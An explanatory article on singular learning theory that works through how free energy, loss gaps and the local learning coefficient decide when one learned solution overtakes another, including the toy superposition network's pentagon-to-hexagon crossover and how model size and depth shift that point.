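# How model size changes the point at which one learned solution overtakes another

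## Loss, degeneracy and how the free energy ranks solutions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs match the data. Usually many different settings match the data about equally well, and two such settings may work by quite different methods. For example, one might apply a short rule while another stores the examples. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2000, describes which method a Bayesian learner favours for a given amount of data. The favoured method can switch abruptly at certain sample sizes.

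### One network, two solutions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct the original six. Its weights represent each input as an arrow in the plane. In one arrangement, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six arrows form a regular hexagon. The hexagon is more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.04819 against 0.06874 for the pentagon. But more parameter settings produce the pentagon, because the three parameters for the unused sixth input can vary over a range without affecting the error, while the hexagon requires specific values for all three.

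A Bayesian learner starts with its probability spread over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the examples. The pentagon starts with an advantage because it has more good settings. The hexagon predicts the data slightly better, so on average it gains a little with each example. Its total gain grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the pentagon's advantage grows far more slowly, so the hexagon must eventually overtake it.

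Here a *solution*, which theory papers also call a *phase*, is a region of parameter space in which the network carries out one algorithm. It has to be a region because a continuous probability distribution gives any single point zero probability. Drawing the borders between regions is partly a matter of judgement. Chen and colleagues sorted parameter settings by how many arrows form the corners of the outer polygon and by how many of the network's biases (constants added before the output) are positive.

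### From loss to free energy

Write $w$ for the full list of parameters and $p(y \mid x, w)$ for the probability that the network with those parameters assigns to output $y$ given input $x$. On $n$ examples, the likelihood loss is the average surprise at the correct outputs:

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

Squared error and cross-entropy, the two most common training losses, fit this form. The expected loss $L(w)$ is the same average over all the data the source could produce. A solution's *achievable loss* is the lowest expected loss that a network of a given size can reach while carrying out that algorithm. The *loss gap* between two solutions is the simpler one's loss minus the more complex one's, so it is positive when the complex one is more accurate.

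The learner also needs a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameters before any data arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed outputs, which is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. The result, after normalisation, is the posterior: the learner's updated distribution over parameters. To find how much posterior weight a region $W$ holds, one integrates over it. The free energy is minus the logarithm of that integral before normalisation:

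$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

When $W$ is the whole parameter space, Watanabe (2022) calls this quantity the minus log marginal likelihood in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. For a single region, it is the *local* free energy. Lower free energy means higher posterior weight, and the difference in free energy between two solutions is their log odds. If one solution's free energy is lower by 5, it has about 148 times the posterior weight of the other.

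The integral can be large because the loss gets very low somewhere in the region, or because much of the region lies close to its lowest loss.

### Degeneracy as a volume

*Degeneracy* is the freedom to change parameters around a solution with little or no change in loss. Networks have plenty of it, and Levine (2026) describes one simple source in *Math for AI safety*. If a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the preceding matrix can take any values, because nothing downstream uses that row's output.

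To measure degeneracy, let $w^*$ be the lowest-loss point in a region and $V(\varepsilon)$ the volume of nearby parameters whose expected loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by at most $\varepsilon$. In the simplest cases, this volume follows a power law as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, named the exponent $\lambda$ the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Halving $\varepsilon$ cuts the volume by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting twice as close to the minimum loss. A solution with a low $\lambda$ is degenerate, and in this sense simple.

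Two examples show how the exponent behaves:

- **A quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions.** If the excess loss is $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, the near-optimal set is a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its volume goes as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$.
- **A flat direction.** If there are two parameters but the excess loss is only $w_1^2$, the near-optimal set is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its area goes as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$, where a two-dimensional bowl would have $\lambda = 1$.

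When the loss is a sum of squares in some of the parameters, $\lambda$ is half the number of squares. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet uses this count for a loss with ten variables but only eight squares, which gives $\lambda = 4$ instead of 5. The same count works for the polygons in the small network, which has 18 parameters. Rotating the whole hexagon does not change the loss, so 17 directions are constrained and $\lambda = 8.5$. Three more directions are unconstrained at the pentagon, so its $\lambda$ is 7. The *complexity gap*, the more complex solution's $\lambda$ minus the simpler one's, is 1.5.

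Counting flat directions is not always enough. A loss of $w^4$ in one parameter has a single isolated minimum, yet $\lambda = 1/4$ because the loss is very flat near that minimum. Levine's example $a^2b^2$ is zero along two crossing lines, and its near-optimal area scales as $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. To account for the logarithm, the general law includes a second number, the multiplicity $m$, and reads $V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$. Researchers usually cannot work out $\lambda$ by hand for realistic networks, so they estimate it by sampling parameters near a trained network.

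### Watanabe's expansion

A parameter setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by $t$ has its weight multiplied by $e^{-nt}$, so settings with $t$ much larger than $1/n$ contribute almost nothing. The remaining weight is roughly the volume of settings within $1/n$ of the minimum loss, which is $c\,n^{-\lambda}$. Minus the logarithm of this volume contributes $\lambda \log n$ plus a constant to the free energy, where $\lambda$ is the volume exponent. For the quadratic bowl, this is the classical result that Levine describes. The posterior shrinks to a ball of radius about $n^{-1/2}$, whose volume scales as $n^{-d/2}$, so each parameter adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ to the free energy.

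That sketch uses the expected loss, whereas a learner has only a random sample. In a bowl, a Gaussian approximation takes care of the difference. It fails when the minimum is degenerate, and Watanabe's achievement was to control the random part there too, with tools from algebraic geometry. His expansion is

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1),$$

where the last term stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. Lau and colleagues show that the same expansion holds for one region at a time, with that region's own best loss, $\lambda$ and $m$, provided $w^*$ is at least as degenerate as any equally good point nearby. In short, for each solution,

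$$F = nL + \lambda\log n + \text{lower-order terms}.$$

Doubling the data doubles the first term but adds only $\lambda \log 2$, about $0.69\lambda$, to the second. The lower-order terms hardly change. $\log\log n$ rises from 1.9 at a thousand examples to 2.6 at a million, and the rest, which includes the prior's contribution, does not grow.

For the polygons at $n = 100$, the hexagon's advantage in the loss term is $100 \times 0.02055$, or about 2, and the pentagon's advantage in the complexity term is $1.5 \times \log 100$, or about 7, so the pentagon has the lower free energy. At $n = 10{,}000$ the advantages are about 206 and 14, so the hexagon has the lower free energy. Setting the two free energies equal gives the *crossover point*, the sample size at which the ranking changes. The published losses are mean squared errors, and the Gaussian likelihood that Chen and colleagues write down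 would halve them. This would raise the crossover point but leave the ranking at both sample sizes unchanged.

If two solutions have the same loss, the first term cancels, and the posterior odds shift towards the solution with the lower $\lambda$ as data accumulates. Wang and Murfet (2026) studied such a case in *Patterning*, using transformers, the architecture behind language models, to classify strings of brackets. One algorithm checks whether the brackets nest properly, another checks only whether there are as many opening as closing brackets, and both classify the training data perfectly. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), the odds in favour of the solution with the lower $\lambda$ grow as $n$ to the power of the difference in $\lambda$, up to logarithmic factors, and the prior only multiplies them by a constant. With a difference of 1.5, ten times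 the data multiplies the odds by about 32. A prior that strongly disfavours the solution with the lower $\lambda$ can therefore only delay its lead, as long as it gives that solution some weight.

The formula is asymptotic, and Murfet points out that in practice nobody knows all the lower-order terms. At small $n$ they can be as large as the terms being compared. The formula also assumes a technical condition called *relatively finite variance*. Roughly, all the best parameters must describe the same distribution, and the fluctuations in the loss must shrink along with its excess over the minimum. The condition holds if some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) extends the theory to models that cannot reproduce it exactly, but he warns in a later review that the condition generally fails for models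 that are both inexact and degenerate. A simple but inaccurate solution falls into this category. Chen and colleagues assume the condition for each of their regions, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

### Sample size, training steps and parameter count

The $n$ in the formula is the sample size, which is the number of independent examples in the dataset. People also use the "size" of a training run to mean the number of training steps, which is how many times the optimiser has updated the parameters, or the parameter count, which is the number of adjustable values in the network. The optimiser is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows loss gradients on small batches and does not sample from the posterior.

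The difference between sample size and training steps matters most in *grokking*, where a network fits its training examples early but starts to do well on new ones only much later. The dataset is fixed throughout, so $n$ and the free-energy ranking stay the same while SGD continues to change the network's parameters. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, explicitly do not equate sample size with training time. They use $\lambda$ to determine whether the posterior favours the *memorising solution*, which stores the training examples, or the *generalising solution*, which applies a rule that also works on new ones. They study separately, by experiment, when SGD moves from one to the other.

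The polygon network shows why this caution is needed. Its posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon as $n$ grows, yet Chen and colleagues never saw an SGD run make that move. They suggest that two regions may be too far apart, or separated by too high a loss barrier, for SGD to move between them. Sample size and training steps are easiest to confuse when a model sees fresh data at every step, as language models often do, because both then rise together. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked estimates of $\lambda$ through training and found that most of the stages they identified coincided with changes in what the model could do, but they describe the link to Bayesian learning as an analogy.

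Parameter count affects Watanabe's expansion only through the loss, $\lambda$ and the lower-order terms. In a quadratic bowl, $\lambda = d/2$, where $d$ is the parameter count. In a degenerate model, the effect of parameter count on these terms may differ from one solution to the next.

### What belongs to the architecture

Both $L$ and $\lambda$ depend on more than the algorithm. Lau and colleagues illustrate this for $\lambda$ with a one-parameter model that blends two functions, $f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The identity is the simpler function by any ordinary standard, yet it has $\lambda = 1/2$ while the lookup table has $\lambda = 1/16$, because the eighth power makes the loss extremely flat near $w = 0$. Replacing $w^8$ with $w$ makes both values $1/2$, even though the two functions are unchanged.

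Lau and colleagues concede that the example is contrived. A real network's parameters define an algorithm internally instead of selecting one of two ready-made ones, and Lau and colleagues think it possible that for neural networks $\lambda$ is, in some sense, independent of the model. If so, a ranking by complexity might carry over from one network to another, though the values of $\lambda$ could still change. For two-layer networks with squared activations, Cullen and colleagues derived a generic $\lambda$ that rises in proportion to the hidden width until it reaches a ceiling. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews *embedding* results, which show that a wide network's loss landscape contains the critical points of every narrower one, but that a minimum in the narrow network may become a saddle or a degenerate valley in the wide one.

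In a large network, the crossover may therefore come at a smaller or larger sample size than the one calculated for a small network, or it may never come. To predict which, we need to know how the loss gap and the complexity gap each change with width, depth and parameter count. How much of this can we learn from theory or measurement before anyone trains the larger network?

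## Calculating when one solution overtakes another in a fixed model

In a network of fixed size, each solution has a fixed achievable loss and a fixed $\lambda$, so only the sample size can change their ranking. Finding the crossover point means solving one equation for $n$.

### The crossover equation

Call the simpler solution 1 and the more complex one 2, and treat the lower-order terms of each free energy as a constant, $c_1$ or $c_2$. The free energies are equal when

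$$nL_1 + \lambda_1\log n + c_1 = nL_2 + \lambda_2\log n + c_2.$$

Collecting terms gives

$$n\,\Delta L = \Delta\lambda\,\log n + \Delta c,$$

where $\Delta L = L_1 - L_2$ is the loss gap, $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_2 - \lambda_1$ is the complexity gap and $\Delta c = c_2 - c_1$. All logarithms are natural.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains this calculation in terms of message length. Suppose we transmit a dataset by first sending a network's weights and then sending whatever the network fails to predict. The more complex solution makes the first part longer by about $\Delta\lambda \log n$, but shortens the second part by $\Delta L$ per example. The crossover occurs when the total reduction in the second part equals the added length of the first.

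Without the constant, the equation depends on a single number, the complexity gap divided by the loss gap:

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = R, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

The equation $n = R\log n$ can be solved by starting with a guess for $n$ and repeatedly replacing it with $R\log n$ until the value stops changing. With $R = 73$ and a first guess of 100, the values run 336, 425, 442 and then settle at 445.

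### When no crossover exists

The derivative of $n/\log n$ is $(\log n - 1)/(\log n)^2$, which is zero at $n = e$. The function falls from infinity just above $n = 1$ to a minimum of $e \approx 2.72$, then rises without limit. If $R$ is below $e$, the equation has no solution, and the more complex solution has the lower free energy at every sample size. If $R$ is above $e$, the equation has two solutions. The smaller lies between 1 and 2.72 examples, where a large-sample formula does not apply, so the larger one is the crossover point.

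A crossover also requires that the loss, $\lambda$ and the constant do not all favour the same solution. If the solution with the lower $\lambda$ is also the more accurate one, a crossover can occur only if the constant favours the other solution. Otherwise, the more accurate solution leads throughout.

If the losses are equal, the equation reduces to $\log n = -\Delta c/\Delta\lambda$. The posterior can then start with the more complex solution, because the prior favours it, and switch to the simpler one as $n$ grows. With $\Delta\lambda = 1.5$ and $\Delta c = -5$, the switch happens at about 28 examples. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calls this a "Type-B" transition, and uses "Type-A" for the more familiar kind, in which the loss falls and $\lambda$ rises.

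If the two values of $\lambda$ are equal, the logarithm disappears and the crossover is at $n = \Delta c/\Delta L$. For example, in the six-input network of Chen and colleagues, one variant of the pentagon fixes the sixth output at 1/12, the average value of the sixth input. It has a loss of 0.06180 and the same $\lambda$ as the hexagon, 8.5. With $\Delta L = 0.01361$ and $\Delta c = 2.75$, the hexagon overtakes this variant at about 202 examples, but by then the ordinary pentagon is ahead of both.

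### How sensitive the crossover is

Taking logarithms of the constant-free equation gives $\log n - \log\log n = \log R$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dn}{n} = \frac{\log n}{\log n - 1}\,\frac{dR}{R}.$$

A 1% rise in $R$ therefore raises the crossover by $\log n/(\log n - 1)$ per cent. This is about 1.08% at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, 1.19% at $n = 600$ and 1.77% at $n = 10$, and it grows without limit as $n$ falls towards $e$. Raising the complexity gap by 1% has almost exactly the same effect as lowering the loss gap by 1%, because the crossover depends only on their ratio.

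The rule applies to small changes. For a large change, such as a doubling of the loss gap, solving the equation again is safer.

### The pentagon and the hexagon

For the pentagon and hexagon, the loss gap is $0.06874 - 0.04819 = 0.02055$ and the complexity gap is 1.5, so $R = 73$. If the constant is zero, the crossover is at 445.

Chen and colleagues estimated the constant from a standard normal prior on every parameter, which adds half the squared length of the parameter vector to the free energy. The hexagon has six arrows of length 1.32, while the pentagon has five of length 1.17. The hexagon's biases are also larger, so the prior adds 6.38 to its free energy and at least 3.62 to the pentagon's, a difference of 2.75. Including this constant in the equation gives $n = 601$. The hexagon's gain in fit is then $601 \times 0.02055 = 12.35$, which equals the sum of 9.60 for its higher $\lambda$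 and 2.75 for the prior.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. The last two rows use the published losses divided by two, to match the Gaussian likelihood.

| Case | Loss gap | Constant | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published losses, no constant | 0.02055 | 0 | 445 |
| Published losses, with constant | 0.02055 | 2.75 | 601 |
| Loss gap doubled, no constant | 0.04110 | 0 | 192 |
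| Loss gap doubled, with constant | 0.04110 | 2.75 | 272 |
| Losses halved, no constant | 0.01028 | 0 | 1,010 |
| Losses halved, with constant | 0.01028 | 2.75 | 1,317 |

Doubling the loss gap cuts the crossover calculated without the constant from 445 to 192, a factor of 2.3. Including the constant raises the original figure of 445 by 35%. Chen and colleagues say the crossover depends mainly on the ratio of the gaps, but acknowledge that the constant can matter significantly. In another pair they examined, where a pentagon overtakes a variant of the square, the constant raises the prediction from 327 to 380, or about 16%.

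With the constant included, the two gaps no longer affect the crossover equally. Near $n = 601$, lowering the loss gap by 1% raises the crossover by 1.14%, while raising the complexity gap by 1% raises it by 0.88%. Adding 1 to the constant raises the crossover by about 9%, or 55 examples.

Small errors in the losses become proportionally larger errors in the gap, because the gap is the difference between two similar numbers. If the hexagon's loss were 1% higher, the loss gap would shrink by 2.3%. Mistakes in $\lambda$ can have a larger effect. Miscounting one flat direction changes $\lambda$ by 0.5, a third of the complexity gap here, and would move the constant-free crossover from 445 to either 273 or 627.

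A constant of a given size matters less when the crossover is at a larger sample size, but its influence fades slowly because it depends on the constant's size relative to $\log n$, which grows slowly. With the same complexity gap and a loss gap small enough to put the constant-free crossover at a million examples, a constant of 2.75 would still raise that crossover by about 14%.

### Testing the prediction by sampling

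Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by drawing parameter settings from the posterior. For each sample size, they generated 10 datasets. On each dataset, they ran six Markov chains with the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard method for drawing from complicated distributions, and kept 3,000 settings in total. They sorted the settings by shape and averaged the proportions over the datasets. The most common shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 examples.

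The switch should be gradual at this scale. The formula gives odds of about 6 to 1 for the pentagon at $n = 500$, even odds at 601, and about 6 to 1 for the hexagon at 700.

They also tried networks with fewer inputs. With four inputs, the square reconstructs everything perfectly and dominated the posterior at every sample size they tried. With five, both the formula and the samples showed a switch from the square to the pentagon. The formula is less precise for this pair because the square's $\lambda$ is harder to determine. Chen and colleagues list values from 4 to 5.5, which give crossovers from 186 to 383 when combined with their prior constant.

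For the six-input network, the prediction of 601 matches the sampled range, but it may not be the right figure to compare. Chen and colleagues say that they sampled with the Gaussian likelihood. If they did, the halved losses apply and the prediction becomes 1,317, about twice the observed value. If the sampling code left out the factor of one half, 601 is the right figure.

The constant is also incomplete. Levine's full Gaussian integral for an ordinary bowl includes a factor of $(2\pi)^{d/2}$ and a term for the bowl's curvature. The hexagon has three more constrained directions than the pentagon, so the $(2\pi)^{d/2}$ factor lowers the hexagon's free energy by $1.5\log 2\pi$, or 2.76. That almost exactly cancels the 2.75 from the prior. The curvature and the size of the pentagon's flat region would also change the constant, but Chen and colleagues did not calculate by how much. A constant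 of about −3.0, which their analysis does not rule out, would put the crossover at 650 with the halved losses.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the switch happens in the predicted direction and at several hundred examples, but weak evidence for the particular value of the constant.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier positions to read, comes to copy information. In this theory, too, the preferred solution changes abruptly at a critical sample size. The weak-copying solution can remain locally stable until that point, so studying it alone may not reveal that the change is near. One must also calculate the free energy of the competing solution.

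*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026) reports no such jump in the networks and tasks it examined. Its test was whether the distribution of total loss has two peaks, as it should near a crossover, where two solutions with different losses share the posterior. Only one peak appeared. However, the method blurs features narrower than a few units of free energy, and a single peak would also be expected at a sample size far from any crossover. The result still suggests that sharp switches may be less common in ordinary networks than the polygon example implies.

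### The switch that SGD did not make

Chen and colleagues also trained the six-input network with SGD on datasets of 1,000 examples. At that size the formula, with the published losses and constant, gives odds of about 1,700 to 1 in favour of the hexagon. They started some runs near a square and 400 others from samples of the posterior at $n = 100$, and trained for 4,500 or 5,000 passes through the data. Several runs changed shape, including from a square to a pentagon, but none moved from the pentagon to the hexagon.

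They conjecture that every switch SGD makes has an underlying posterior crossover. Their free-energy curves cross as the conjecture requires for most of the switches they saw, but the analysis was inconclusive for two because the predicted crossovers came at very small $n$. They do not claim that every crossover leads to a switch, so a crossover point does not predict whether or when SGD will switch. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested whether free-energy differences predict how long a switch takes during training, with mixed results both in this autoencoder model and in networks learning modular addition.

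### When the formula is unreliable

Small samples are the clearest problem. Below about 400 examples, Chen and colleagues found that the posterior was too spread out for their categories to work well. Many sampled settings were far from any polygon they had identified, or near the border between two regions. Other high-loss shapes also gained noticeable weight. They advise against reading much into the match between theory and experiment in this range, and the constant-free crossover for a doubled loss gap would fall within it.

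The formula should improve at very large sample sizes, but the test stops working. At $n = 4{,}000$, most of the Markov chains stayed near the shape where they started, so the proportions reflected the starting points instead of the posterior.

Even at moderate sample sizes, the crossover varies between datasets, because the posterior depends on the losses on the actual sample, while the formula uses expected losses. When two solutions make different predictions, the random part of $n\,\Delta L$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, faster than the $\log n$ term.

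The polygons show how large this effect can be. The pentagon always outputs zero for the input it ignores, so its average squared error on that input is 1/3. On each of the other five inputs its error is 0.016, compared with 0.048 for the hexagon. The hexagon's overall advantage therefore comes entirely from the ignored input. In a dataset of 600 examples, that input appears about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 9. Nine extra appearances shift the free-energy difference by about 2.9 and make the crossover happen roughly 160 examples earlier, while nine fewer delay it by a similar amount. Averaging over ten datasets reduces this variation but does not remove it.

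A pentagon can ignore any one of the six inputs. All six versions have the same expected loss, but the posterior gives most weight to whichever version ignores the rarest input in the sample. This tends to make the hexagon overtake the pentagon later. Because the six versions describe different distributions, the pentagon region as a whole also breaks the condition that all its best parameters describe the same one. Treating the versions as separate solutions would avoid this problem. Watanabe notes that the free energy behaves differently when the condition fails, so the $\lambda \log n$ term itself may need checking.

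Solving the equation again with the constant and both gaps at the ends of their plausible ranges shows how uncertain the crossover is. If the answers differ by a factor of two, the crossover is known only to within that factor. Small errors in the loss gap matter most when the gap is close to zero. With a complexity gap of 1.5 and no constant, a loss gap of 0.001 puts the crossover at about 14,000 examples, and a gap of 0.0001 puts it at about 180,000. If the uncertainty in the loss gap includes zero, the more complex solution may never overtake the simpler one.

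## Finding how each solution's loss changes with model size

The loss gap depends on the network as well as the data, because a larger network may carry out either algorithm more accurately. If the larger network contains the smaller one, each algorithm's achievable loss is the same or lower in the larger network, but theory does not determine how much lower.

### Copying a small network into a larger one

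Take a network with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons, and add one more neuron with an outgoing weight of zero:

$$f_{\text{wide}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{h} a_j\,\sigma(u_j\cdot x) + 0\cdot\sigma(u_{h+1}\cdot x) = f_{\text{narrow}}(x).$$

Here $u_j$ holds a neuron's incoming weights, $a_j$ is its outgoing weight and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The two networks produce the same output for every input, so they have the same expected loss. The copy is one of the wide network's settings for the narrow network's algorithm, so the wide network's achievable loss for that algorithm cannot be higher than the narrow one's. This argument, called zero-padding, applies at each step of a nested series, in which each network contains the one before.

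*Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) shows how to enlarge a transformer without changing its function. New neurons and attention heads need zero outgoing weights, as above. A transformer adds each layer's result to a running vector, so a new layer changes nothing if the weights that write its result are zero. The transformers in this paper also divide the running vector by its root mean square. Widening the vector with zeros lowers that value, so the scaling weights that follow must shrink to compensate. Going from 512 to 2,048 dimensions, for example, halves the root mean square, so those weights must be halved too. Some transformers also subtract the vector's mean, which makes exact copying harder. *Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (2023) shows that most earlier growth methods do not preserve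 the function exactly with this kind of normalisation.

Besides zero-padding, a copy can be made by splitting a neuron. In *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced a neuron with two that had the same incoming weights and divided the original outgoing weight between them. They also found signs that networks reach such copies during training. When they trained a network with 500 hidden neurons, the loss stalled at a point where the output closely matched that of the best one-neuron network.

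Models with more parameters do not always form a nested series. A deep, narrow network may have more parameters than a shallow, wide one without containing it. A looped network applies the same layer repeatedly, so it cannot set only the extra pass to zero. Even when a larger network can copy a smaller one, the copy may be guaranteed to match only on the training inputs. *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis* (2022) maps shallow networks into deeper ones this way, which limits the deeper network's training loss but not its expected loss on new data.

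The argument also does not show what loss training will reach. According to *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026), a widened copy can inherit symmetries that delay the use of its new neurons. Separate runs at the same size can also end very differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a synthetic task in which mean accuracy falls over some ranges of model size, while the average of the successful runs keeps improving. The best runs are therefore better than the mean for estimating achievable loss.

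### How the gap can widen, narrow or change sign

Along a nested series, both losses can only fall or stay level, but the gap between them can widen or narrow. Suppose that in a small network the simple solution has a loss of 1.00 and the complex one has a loss of 0.95, a gap of 0.05. The table shows three possible outcomes in a larger network.

| Simple solution's loss | Complex solution's loss | New gap | Change |
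|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | Widens |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | Narrows |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 | Changes sign |

An algorithm's loss can depend on model size in three broad ways. Some algorithms can be implemented exactly above a certain size. Beyond that size, extra parameters don't reduce the loss, and any remaining loss comes from noise in the data or from the algorithm's own inaccuracy.

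Other algorithms can only be approximated at any finite size, though larger models can approximate them more closely. Their loss often follows a curve such as $f + cN^{-a}$, where $N$ is the parameter count, $f$ is the loss floor, $c$ scales the excess loss above that floor, and $a$ sets how quickly the excess shrinks as $N$ grows.

An algorithm can also require a minimum depth or width. Below that minimum, no parameter setting implements it, so it has no region in parameter space, no free energy and no crossover at any sample size. Memorising solutions can have such a minimum because a network of a given size can store only a limited amount of information.

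In very large networks, the sign of the gap depends on which solution has the lower floor. If the complex solution does, it eventually becomes more accurate, however poorly small networks approximate it. If the floors are equal, the gap shrinks towards zero as networks grow. If the complexity gap stays fixed, the crossover then moves to ever larger sample sizes, even though both solutions are improving.

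In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) explains where a loss floor can come from by modeling the target as a sum of independent components. The components that an architecture can never represent set the floor, and those it can represent but has not yet learned make up the rest of the loss. Two systems with the same floor can therefore have different losses at any finite size.

### A worked example

Suppose the simple solution can be implemented exactly at every model size, with a loss of 1.00, while the complex solution's loss is $0.90 + 10/\sqrt{N}$. Let the complexity gap stay at 100, and ignore the constant in the crossover equation. The crossover for each $N$ is then the larger root of $n/\log n = 100/\Delta L$.

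| Parameters | Complex solution's loss | Loss gap | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.10 | −0.10 | None |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0 | None |
| 12,100 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 129,000 |
| 40,000 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 10,300 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9,100 |

Up to 10,000 parameters, the simple solution has the lower free energy at every sample size, because it is at least as accurate and has the lower $\lambda$. Experiments that varied only the amount of data would not show that this could change in larger models. Measuring the complex solution's loss at different model sizes would suggest it, because that loss falls from 1.10 to 1.00 between 2,500 and 10,000 parameters.

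Just above 10,000 parameters, a crossover exists but requires a great deal of data. The number of examples needed to reach it falls by a factor of 6.5 between 12,100 and 40,000 parameters, but only about halves over the next 25-fold increase in model size. No network in this series has a crossover below about 9,100 examples, because the gap never exceeds 0.10.

These figures depend on the assumption that the complexity gap stays fixed, which need not hold in real networks.

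### Width and depth in in-context regression

In-context regression is one of the few tasks for which researchers have derived loss as a function of both width and depth. Each prompt contains example inputs $x$ with labels $y = \beta \cdot x$. The hidden vector $\beta$ changes from prompt to prompt, and the network must predict the label of a new input.

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) analysed this task in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* using linear attention, a simplified form of attention that uses raw matching scores as weights. In their model, each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The benefit of adding layers depends on whether the inputs' covariance (how they vary and correlate) is the same in every prompt.

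If the covariance is fixed and prompts are very long, a one-layer network can store the inverse of the covariance in its weights and reach zero loss in a single step, so extra layers don't reduce the loss further.

If the covariance is randomly rotated from prompt to prompt, no stored inverse fits every prompt, and the network has to use ordinary gradient descent. When the inputs are scaled so that their variance in the strongest direction is 1, the share of the squared error that remains after $D$ layers in a direction with variance $s$ is about $(1-s)^{2D}$. With eight layers, almost nothing remains where $s = 0.5$, but 85% remains where $s = 0.01$.

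This leads to a power law in depth:

1. Suppose the $k$-th strongest direction has variance $k^{-\nu}$. After $D$ layers, the error that remains is mostly in directions with variance below about $1/D$, which are those beyond $k = D^{1/\nu}$.
2. Suppose also that the directions beyond the $k$-th contribute an amount proportional to $k^{-\nu\beta'}$ to the variance of the labels. Here $\beta'$ is a number that describes the task, not the hidden vector.
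3. Putting $k = D^{1/\nu}$ into that expression gives a loss proportional to $D^{-\beta'}$.

A network of width $M$ can represent only about $M$ directions, which adds a separate term proportional to $M^{-\nu\beta'}$. For long prompts and long training, the loss is then roughly

$$L \approx c_M M^{-\nu\beta'} + c_D D^{-\beta'}.$$

With $\beta' = 1$ and $\nu = 2$, doubling the depth halves the depth term, and doubling the width cuts the width term to a quarter. Widening the network at a fixed depth eventually stops helping, because the depth term remains. The same number of extra parameters can therefore change the loss by very different amounts, depending on whether they add depth or width.

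The theory also shows that whether the loss gap between two solutions grows or shrinks with depth can depend on the data. On fixed-covariance data with long prompts, the solution that stores the inverse covariance has zero loss at every depth, while the loss of ordinary gradient descent falls towards zero as depth grows, so the gap shrinks. On rotated data, gradient descent still improves with depth, but a stored inverse fits only one covariance. Bordelon and colleagues did not calculate free energies for the two solutions, so the theory does not predict where one would overtake the other.

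When prompts are short, depth can reduce the loss even for the simplest inputs, which vary equally in all directions. Let $\alpha$ be the number of examples divided by the number of input dimensions. Minimising Bordelon and colleagues' loss formula for one layer gives $1/(1+\alpha)$, although the paper prints $(1+\alpha)^{-2}$. With unlimited depth, the loss is $1-\alpha$ for $\alpha$ below 1 and zero otherwise. Adding depth can therefore reduce the loss from 0.5 to zero at $\alpha = 1$, but only from 0.09 to zero at $\alpha = 10$.

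Most transformers use softmax attention, which can put nearly all its weight on one position. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with linear attention on two tasks. In the easier task, an example in the prompt matches the new input, and the network only has to copy that example's label. A single softmax layer reached zero loss, while linear attention approached the answer gradually as depth increased. In the harder task, the target is the average label of the two examples most similar to the new input. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers because it cannot single out those examples. With softmax attention, the loss fell towards a floor as the depth $D$ increased, and the excess above the floor was roughly proportional to $1/D$.

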